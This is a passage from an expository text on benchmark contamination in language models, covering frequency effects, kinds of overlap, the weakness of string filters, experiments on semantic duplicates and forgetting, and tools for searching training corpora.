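Data cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was trained on the games but played badly in conversation. Dynomight's later experiments suggest that the chat format also matters. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes how Dynomight elicited play almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's from GPT-4o, a chat model, by showing it three examples and having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own. Most likely, OpenAI's models learned chess from selected games, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stood out because people could prompt it in the format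 of those games.

Chess ability has since become common. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles in most categories tested, where the older Claude 3.5 Haiku solved fewer than a fifth. But puzzle scores are weak evidence of general chess skill. KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model presented in *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), can only do chess puzzles, yet it beat recent open chess-trained language models on beginners' puzzles.

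### Accuracy that follows frequency

When the training data is public, a researcher can count how often something occurs in it and compare the count with the model's accuracy. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted numbers in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte corpus it learned from. Then they had it add and multiply, always combining a number below 100 with one from 1 to 50. They measured the effect of frequency as a gap:

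Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 points higher with the most frequent numbers than with the least frequent ones. It therefore got at most about 22 percent right with the least frequent numbers. On addition problems, it got 88 percent right, and the gap was 17 points. Even the least frequent numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile.

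Part of the gap may reflect difficulty, since the small and round numbers that are common in text are also easier to multiply. But difficulty can hardly explain why GPT-J did more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Razeghi and colleagues said they were not making a causal claim. They also found one task, converting decades to years, where eight examples brought GPT-J to nearly 100 percent accuracy and the gap disappeared. That task only requires adding a zero.

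Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models that match pictures to descriptions or generate pictures from them. Researchers call a model's success "zero-shot" when the model gets no labelled examples for the test. Many readers take this to mean that the model has never encountered the thing in the picture. Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how many images in each of five training datasets both showed each concept and mentioned it in the caption. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models.

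Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

performance ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in images therefore brings the same improvement. If going from 1,000 pictures of a bird to 10,000 raises accuracy by five points, the next five points take 100,000 pictures.

Common concepts might have more training pictures that resemble the test pictures. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but the trend remained. It also held for models trained entirely on artificial images and captions. The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

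Counts like these are useful even when a developer keeps its training data secret, because a concept that is rare in one web dataset is usually rare in the others. The correlations between four of the datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

### Frequency and recall

People can know a general method and still apply it more reliably to familiar material. They read common words faster than rare ones, and most adults are surer of 5 × 5 than of 7 × 8, but they can still read an unfamiliar word or multiply two new numbers. Similarly, a model that is more accurate on material that appeared more often in its training data is not necessarily only recalling what it has seen.

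The frequency studies also don't count what recall requires. To recall that 23 × 18 is 414, a model needs to have seen that product, but Razeghi and colleagues' simplest measure counts how often "23" occurs anywhere, including in dates and prices. A common number might help because its products are common, or because the model has learned more about the number itself. Razeghi and colleagues also counted how often a number and the answer occurred within five words of each other. On that measure the gap in multiplication grew to 90 points, which fits recall better, though these counts too are confounded with difficulty.

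The meaning of a frequency effect depends on whether the task has a rule. A wormsnake's appearance doesn't reveal its English name, so even a perfect learner has to see the name and the animal together at some point. More examples will also help it tell the animal from similar snakes. A model that recognizes a new photograph of a wormsnake has generalized from old photographs. Udandarao and colleagues are right that this is not success on an unseen concept, but their result does not show that the model is only recalling its training data.

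Multiplication does have a rule, and it is the same for 23 as for 24. The comparison with people is weaker support for a capability here, because an adult who hesitates over 23 × 18 can work it out on paper, while GPT-J mostly failed with the less frequent numbers. It lacked a capability for two-digit multiplication, whatever mixture of recall and partial method produced its correct answers. The case for a general method is better for addition, where GPT-J was right far more often and the gap between frequent and less frequent numbers was much smaller.

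Later results suggest that frequency still matters, but less as models improve. Udandarao and colleagues found that larger image models had a smaller gap in performance between rare and common concepts. OpenAI's o1 did almost as well on a rare cipher shift as on rot-13, though only for ordinary sentences.

The time when a skill appears is a poor guide to which data taught it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined copies of language models saved at different points in pretraining. A simple classifier could tell from the internal state of early copies that the subject of a sentence was plural, even though those copies still gave "is" a higher probability than "are". The final step, which turns internal information into words, had not yet developed enough to use it. The same could happen with translation, where earlier work used a model's output to date the change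 from copying words to translating them. A search limited to the text a model processed just before a skill appeared may therefore miss earlier data that taught it.

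## Kinds of overlap between training data and test

Training data can overlap with a test in several ways, from a full copy of a question to a page on a related subject. Each kind of overlap helps a model to a different degree, and some are much harder to find than others. A developer who says the test was not in the training data may be right about only some of these kinds.

For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." A nested list contains other lists, and flattening it means moving all the elements into one plain list.

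| Kind of overlap | Example for this exercise | What the model can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same sentence and the same solution | The answer |
| Near copy | The sentence with "a given" changed to "the given" | The answer |
| Translation | The exercise in German, or the solution in JavaScript | The answer, if the model can convert it |
| Semantic duplicate | A differently written function that takes "a list that may contain other lists" and returns all the elements in one | A method that solves the exercise |
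| Same task, other items | An exercise on reversing a string, with its solution | Practice at writing short functions |
| Similar topic only | A tutorial on what nested lists are | Background knowledge |

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the semantic duplicate in the table in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They found it in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. MBPP's solution loops through the list, while the function in the training data calls itself on every inner list. The two programs share little text, but a model that learned either one could solve the exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a harder problem that includes the test problem also counts.

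### What string filters catch

Developers usually look for overlap by comparing strings of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 flagged a test item if any 13 consecutive words in it (a 13-gram) also appeared in the training data. It flagged a shorter item only if the whole item appeared. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching runs of 50 characters instead.

These filters work well on long items, because a copied page almost always keeps 13 consecutive words even after some editing. They are weaker on short items such as the description of the flattening exercise, which has ten words and 58 characters. Changing "a given" to "the given" breaks the whole-sentence match and cuts the longest run of shared characters to 29, so both filters miss the near copy if they check only the description. A paraphrase such as "Given a list that may contain other lists, return all its elements in one flat list" doesn't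 share even two consecutive words with the original. A developer could look for shorter matches, but many exercises that have nothing to do with nested lists also begin with "write a function to".

Removing exact copies still leaves a model plenty to memorize. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of research on language models, describes work showing that models can piece together a memory of a text from several partly matching versions. Arena, an organisation that ranks language models, reported that a 13-billion-parameter model scored 85.9 on MMLU after training on rephrased test questions. Paraphrases and translations got past both string filters and searches that compare texts by meaning.

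### The overlap in GPT-3's training data

When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it tried to remove everything in the training data that overlapped with its benchmarks. A bug in the filtering left some overlap in, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again, so it estimated the effect instead. For each benchmark, it set aside every item with a 13-gram match in the training data and compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on all of them. A lower score on the clean items would suggest that contamination had raised the result.

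For a quarter of the benchmarks, the filter flagged more than half the items, yet most scores hardly changed. OpenAI's staff then read some of the matches and found many false alarms. On three reading tests, the filter had flagged over 90 percent of the items, but in every case they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. In a test of unscrambling words, many matches were trivial palindromes such as "kayak = kayak".

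Other matches were real, including 132 items from the Winograd test, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. These items appeared in the training data in a different format from the one OpenAI used. GPT-3 scored 2.6 percent lower on the clean items, and OpenAI marked the result with an asterisk. It also left out several benchmarks based on Wikipedia because the training data contained almost all of their text.

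The comparison assumes that clean and flagged items are equally difficult. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored three points lower on the clean items. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorize much less, showed the same drop, so OpenAI suspected that the flagged items were easier. It could not prove this, so it marked the PIQA result with an asterisk too. Easier clean items could also hide a real effect of contamination.

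Developers have kept using this kind of analysis, with varying results. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers estimated that overlap might have added up to 8 points to its PIQA score and 14 to its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results overall. It also reported no contamination in a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, but outsiders later disputed this, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024).

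### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

String filters cannot show how common semantic duplicates are. To find out, Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, made up of a 1 percent sample of the pretraining text and all the post-training data. Like the search for translations in PaLM's data, theirs compared texts by lists of numbers representing meaning, which an embedding model produces. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

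cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning according to the embedding model. For each test item, the researchers took passages from the most similar 0.1 percent of each dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check whether up to 100 of them were duplicates. This second step was necessary because even among passages with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85 percent were duplicates.

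The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs that posed the same problem. It missed 30 percent of the pairs for CodeForces, a benchmark from the contest site, and 16.5 percent for MBPP when the test problem was only part of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of the pairs that were not duplicates. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs the judge had accepted.

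Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data. But false positives can also raise the figures. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, an item with no duplicates has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing to have at least one among 100 candidates. The recheck should have removed many of these errors, and the MBPP result hardly depends on them, since the closest match was already a duplicate for 90 percent of items. That was true of only 28 percent of CodeForces problems, so the 76 percent figure is less certain. The recheck also used a looser standard than the definition, accepting a training problem that gave significant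 help with a major part of the test problem even if it did not solve all of it.

The researchers then ran the duplicates through the filters that developers use. The best one, OpenAI's 50-character match, removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP ones. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch. Even so, when a string filter finds no matches, that is very weak evidence that the training data contains no equivalent of a test item.

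Some developers now add other checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including the cipher problems from KOR-Bench, by matching strings, searching for near duplicates and judging similarity in meaning. These sets form about 5 million possible pairs. Comparing a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens with test items would produce far too many pairs to judge one by one.

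The search also found verbatim copies. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, but at least 49.5 percent of the benchmark was in the model's reinforcement learning data, with solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the model's score to rise from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during reinforcement learning. They found no duplicates in the data for the preceding stage, when the score rose from 18 to 28.4 percent, and attribute that gain to better reasoning. Outsiders could find the error only because Olmo 3's developers had published their data. The developers have since fixed it.

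### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates does not show that they improve scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether they do by splitting each of three benchmarks in half and training Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step answers that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark meant to require similar skills. The table gives the percentages of correct answers. Scores without extra training are for the whole benchmark.

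| Benchmark | Extra training | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, same logic in a new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
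| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points even on mysteries that had no duplicates in its training data. It could not have recalled those answers, so it must have learned something that applies to the whole benchmark. All the mysteries come from one generating program, and each has two suspects. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the most similar non-duplicate passages in its own data, its score hardly changed, so similarity of topic was not enough to produce the gain. Some of the gain may have come from imitating Claude's way of solving this kind of puzzle.

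Spiesberger and colleagues call such a result shallow generalization, meaning that the gains reach unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak. The control for MuSR is True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scores 28 percent when guessing would get about 24. A model that cannot do a test at all may show no improvement on it even if its reasoning has become somewhat better. The control for ZebraLogic is ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. The control for MBPP, HumanEval, is the closest match of the three, and the model gained almost 12 points on it from the semantic duplicates, so there the generalization was not shallow. The researchers acknowledge these problems and recommend controls on which a model scores well above chance.

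They also tried to reproduce the natural rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of a given test item. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained only on ordinary examples.

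This is a sizeable effect, but the amount of semantic duplicates was realistic only for MBPP. The search had found none for MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Easy programming exercises are much more common on the web than logically equivalent murder mysteries, so ordinary training data may do little to raise scores on a benchmark like MuSR. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on ordinary examples fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent on the unseen items between the fifth and tenth passes.

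### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems that require a written solution. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. With up to 10 copies, they did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

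The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and also when they changed only the numbers. Even the most contaminated models solved almost none of the changed problems. This is memorization in the strict sense, since success depended on having seen the particular item. But the uncontaminated models solved almost no problems either. Models this small had hardly any mathematical ability to build on, and a larger one might learn a usable method from the same solutions.

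A copy can affect a model well before it affects the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how badly the models predicted the official solutions, and modelled this loss as

*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) · *C*^(−α(*R*))

where *C* is the amount of computation in training, *R* is the number of copies, and *E*(*R*) is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. Without copies, they estimated *E* at 3.59. With a single copy, almost every model they trained got below that. One copy therefore made the solutions more probable than any amount of clean training would have, by this estimate, although the models still could not write them out.

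Far fewer copies of the test questions can raise a model's score when the test is multiple-choice. Bordt and colleagues mixed questions from seven such benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and held out 10,000 others. A model with 350 million parameters, about the size of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest, scored 11 points higher on questions it had seen four times than on the held-out ones. The model only has to pick one option per question, whereas reproducing a memorized solution requires it to get tens or hundreds of tokens right in sequence.

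Translation also requires a written answer. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) added test sentences to the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. When the sentences appeared with their translations, the larger model's scores rose by up to 30 BLEU points, and its average gain was 2.5 times the smaller one's. Scores on a newer test that was not in the data improved by up to 26 points less, so most of the largest gains did not reflect better translation. Adding only the original sentences, or only the translations, had little consistent effect. This supports OpenAI's decision not to worry about matches in GPT-3's data that lacked the answers.

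Kocyigit and colleagues also added test items in Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese to the training data, which otherwise contained none of these three languages. Scores stayed below 2 BLEU even with 100 copies of each item. The models apparently needed some other training in a language before they could memorize translations from it.

Memorized translations can also raise scores for pairs of languages that a model has not seen together. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model trained on the FLORES translation benchmark. Its scores were inflated even for translation directions it had not been trained on, because it had memorized the sentences it was supposed to produce. A tester who removed only the language pairs seen in training would have missed this inflation.

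### Forgetting

The experiments so far suggest that even a little contamination could ruin a multiple-choice benchmark, but Bordt and colleagues found that the effect depends on how much other text the model trains on. A common rule, named after the model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. When trained on twice that amount, a model with 124 million parameters scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on unseen ones. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers put all the copies early in training and then continued with fresh text for five times the Chinchilla amount, even 144 copies of a question no longer gave the model an advantage.

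They found the same effect in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of several benchmarks partway through its training raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87 percent, to about two points. Schaeffer and colleagues also saw fresh text dilute contamination in their experiments. Developers of current models often train on well over ten times the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies of a benchmark in a web crawl may make little difference to the final score. *The Contamination Paradox* is about the apparent conflict between experiments in which leaked test items have a large effect and those in which they have almost none.

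Forgetting protects less reliably against inflated scores when copies of test items are spread throughout training, as copies from the web usually are. Kocyigit and colleagues found that evenly spread copies inflated final scores most, and Bordt and colleagues also saw stronger effects from examples that kept recurring. A model also has little time to forget what it learns at the end of training, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The forgetting experiments measured how fast models forget particular items, but a general method learned from semantic duplicates could last longer, because other training text keeps reinforcing the method.

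### Training on the test task

A model can also prepare for a test without seeing any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. To compare models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted

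*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The advantage of the newer models, θ, was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests. The older models had scored lower mostly because they lacked practice at this kind of question.

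A further experiment makes it unlikely that memorized test items explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored them by which answer they assigned the highest probability. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Conversely, their advantage on MMLU nearly disappeared without the list. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

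With the extra practice, abilities also seemed to emerge after less pretraining. Without it, older models needed about 10²² computing operations of pretraining to do better than chance on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed only about 6 × 10²⁰. Scoring the models on a continuous measure had not removed the jump in performance. Small models may therefore seem to lack some abilities only because they have not practised the test format.

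### Where contamination ends

Researchers disagree about whether practice of this kind is contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that it is "not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up. In their view, an evaluator should give every model the same practice before comparing them. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, counting only help with particular test items as contamination. They propose a way to subtract the effect of memorized items from a score, but they leave in any benefit those items bring on other questions because they regard it as part of generalization.

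Li and Flanigan, in *Task Contamination*, use "contamination" more broadly. They consider a model contaminated for a task if it has trained on examples of that task, even if the test uses other examples, because researchers can no longer say that it does the task with few or no examples. Spiesberger and colleagues also argue that if training on duplicates of half a benchmark raises scores on the other half but nowhere else, the benchmark no longer measures the general skill it was built for. They consider the objection that developers might train models on every common task, in which case shallow generalization could be good enough in practice. They accept this as a legitimate aim, but say that developers should then state that they are no longer testing models on unfamiliar problems.

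The two answers concern different claims. Training on thousands of short Python functions doesn't undermine the claim that a model can write them, provided that it also succeeds on functions outside the benchmark. But the same training contradicts the claim that nobody trained the model to write such functions, even if no training example resembles a test item. A developer can therefore have an uncontaminated benchmark, by the narrower definition, and still be wrong to say that the model was never trained for the skill.

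## Searching the training data

The most direct way to check whether training contained a relevant signal is to search the training data. A fast disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes a second would need more than ten hours to read 46 terabytes of text, which is too slow to repeat for every query. Search tools therefore build an index of the text once and use it to answer every query.

### Sorting a text by its endings

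One such index is the suffix array. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, illustrate it with the string "aabaca". A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the text, so this string has six. Here they are in alphabetical order, with positions counted from 0:

| Row | Starts at | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a | c |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca | none |
| 3 | 1 | abaca | a |
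| 4 | 3 | aca | b |
| 5 | 2 | baca | a |
| 6 | 4 | ca | a |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Each occurrence of a string in the text begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count the letter "a", a program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 1 and 4, so "a" occurs four times. The program finds each row by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the answer, and repeating with the other half. About 43 such steps narrow 5 trillion rows down to one.

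The sorted list also gives partial matches. The string "abb" doesn't occur in the text, but it would sort between rows 3 and 4. Row 3 begins with "ab", the longest prefix of "abb" that the text contains.

Infini-gram, Liu and colleagues' search engine, does this with tokens instead of letters. It covers four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens and uses seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes. Sorting the 1.4 trillion tokens of one corpus, RedPajama, took about two days on a single machine with 128 processors. Counting a string in that corpus then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

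Its successor, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), needs much less space. It uses an FM-index, a structure from 2000 that biologists use to search genomes. The index keeps a compressed copy of the table's last column and only one in 32 of the starting positions. With a marker for the end of the text, the last column is enough to reconstruct the whole text backwards, so the index doesn't need a separate copy. It takes up 44 percent as much space as the text itself. In about 50 days on one machine, Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, DCLM-baseline (17 terabytes of filtered web text) and three web crawls from early 2025.

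Infini-gram mini has a smaller index than the original infini-gram, but it is slower. Counting how often a string occurs takes at most 0.4 seconds for strings of up to ten characters, but 25 seconds for a string of 1,000 characters in DCLM-baseline. Infini-gram mini finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, and it is too slow to look for documents that contain two different strings, which the original infini-gram can do.

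### Search tools for open corpora

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) indexed ten corpora, totalling more than 35 terabytes, with Elasticsearch, a search engine that works like a book's index, listing the documents that contain each word. They searched four of the corpora for 82 test datasets and did not find 67 of them.

They also counted features of whole corpora, which can reveal things that nobody thought to search for. In the Pile, nearly 1 percent of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long. These were computer-generated mathematics exercises from DeepMind, cut off at a fixed length. GPT-J, the model whose arithmetic Razeghi and colleagues tested, was trained on the Pile, so its training data included generated exercises as well as the sums in ordinary text.

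The ROOTS search tool covers the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. It offers an exact search, which is sensitive to capitals and punctuation, and a fuzzy search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Someone has to read the results to check that they are relevant. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that a search for the death of Queen Elizabeth produced 231 references, but they were to Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. The researchers also found Danish and Ukrainian text, although neither is among the corpus's 46 official languages.

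Finding a text in the training corpus does not show that the model learned it. BLOOM could not complete a passage from *Macbeth* that appeared in at least seven sources in its corpus, though it could complete Hamlet's more famous "To be or not to be" speech, which appeared in at least 47.

### From an answer back to the data

OLMoTrace works in the other direction, starting from something a model wrote. It covers the complete training data of several OLMo models, and for the largest that means 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

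1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, using the partial-match trick from the suffix array.
2. It estimates how unusual each stretch is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the most unusual ones. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
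5. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer.

The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the solution in the post-training data. That line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model had therefore been trained on this step, but the match does not explain how the model came to use it in this problem.

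*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in describing the method as a way to identify memorized content, using a short biography of Celine Dion as its example. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of an answer. Matches of about six tokens are also normal in new writing that nobody copied. The infini-gram researchers compared human writing from a held-out part of the Pile with the Pile's training set, after removing training documents that overlapped with it too much. For more than 90 percent of the tokens in this writing, at least the four preceding tokens occurred in the same order somewhere in the training set. The median was six preceding tokens.

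OLMoTrace can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. It did better on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name.

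### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can find a source that shares no wording with the query, but it takes far more computing power than exact search. Spiesberger and colleagues, who used it to look for semantic duplicates, needed about two days on eight H100s (expensive AI chips) to process 260 gigabytes. At that rate, the same chips would take about a year to process the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues indexed for exact search in 50 days on one ordinary machine.

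An embedding search also always returns the closest passages it can find. This can be useful when there is no match, because an exact search would only return a count of zero. For the murder mysteries in MuSR, the highest similarity to anything in the data was only about 0.4, and the researchers saw no similar puzzles when they read the closest passages.

### A query plan for one skill

Suppose a developer reports that a model can decode rotation ciphers at a shift of 8 and that nobody trained it to. One of the test messages is "ummb um ib vwwv", which means "meet me at noon". A search could go from the narrowest queries to the broadest:

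| Search for | Example queries | What a real hit would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items | "ummb um ib vwwv" | The model may have seen this test message |
| Templates | "rot-8", "shift of 8", "wn bpm" | Training contained other shift-8 messages |
| Answers alone | "meet me at noon" | The model may have guessed a familiar sentence |
| Tutorials | "replace each letter with", "% 26" | Training contained the rule |
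| Related tasks | "rot-13", "Vigenère", "caesar_cipher" | Training contained practice on variants |

If the tester made up the messages, an exact search will almost certainly find nothing, and that result is no evidence about the skill. The search is still worth doing for messages from a published test.

Templates are fixed patterns around or inside the items. In a cipher with a shift of 8, "the" becomes "bpm", but a search for "bpm" would also return a lot of writing about music, where it means beats per minute. "Of the" becomes "wn bpm", which is much less likely to occur by accident. Infini-gram can also search for documents that contain both "bpm" and "cipher".

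The tester should search for the answers by themselves because a model may decode a few words and fill in the rest from memory. If the hidden sentence is a famous quotation, the tester should replace it with a newly written sentence. Tutorials may explain the cipher's rule in words or in code, so the search should cover both. Programs for this cipher often contain "% 26", which makes the alphabet start again after "z".

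A text search isn't enough for the last row. The caesar_cipher program in Reasoning Gym generates its exercises while a model is training, so they may not be in any stored corpus. The tester also has to check the list of training environments.

Hits in different rows contradict different versions of "never trained for". A solved shift-8 message contradicts the claim that the corpus contained no instances of the task, even if it isn't one of the test messages. A solved shift-3 message contradicts only the claim that no training task shared the rule, and only if all shifts count as one rule.

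### GPT-3 and three-digit sums

OpenAI ran a search like this in 2020, when it found that GPT-3 could do arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, the model got 80.4 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions right, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). To check whether the model had memorized the answers, the researchers searched the training data for each addition problem in two forms, such as "412 + 389 =" and "412 plus 389". They found 17 of 2,000 addition problems and 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems, according to OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

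The search would have missed "412+389" without spaces, the same numbers in the opposite order, and sums set out in columns. But GPT-3 answered about 1,600 of the 2,000 additions correctly. If it recalled all of those answers, the search must have missed about 99 of every 100 problems that were in the data. For subtraction, it must have missed nearly all of them. This is hard to believe. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

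Recall may still explain some correct sums. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what language models can do, GPT-3 could add large numbers that may be common in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321, but did poorly on large numbers in general. It got only 25.5 percent of four-digit additions right, so whatever method it had learned did not extend far beyond small numbers.

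The 17 matches also count against the claim that GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers without seeing examples. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If the test problems were typical, a match rate of 0.85 percent means that nearly 7,000 of these pairs appeared in the training data as additions. OpenAI used the search only to test for memorization. It was a good test for that purpose, and GPT-3 probably didn't recall most of its answers.

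### The robot and the air fryer

A more recent search followed a surprising result in robotics. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that controls robots using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The company says the model can perform tasks "never seen in its training data". One was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, for which the staff had collected no demonstrations. When they told the robot only to do that, it managed part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

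The staff then tried to find out how the robot knew what an air fryer was. "After a lot of searching", they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some material in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The BusinessGhana news article *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…* reported only two relevant recordings in all. One came from an open-source dataset and showed a robot putting a plastic bottle into an air fryer. The company's own count is the better one to use. But if the article describes the bottle recording correctly, the training data contained most of the physical task, with a different robot and a different object.

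*π0.7*, the company's technical paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues, is more careful than the announcement. It says that it is hard to determine which tasks the model has seen, because a skill may be in the data under another label or as part of another task. A search of the recordings by label will miss any skill that the annotators didn't write down.

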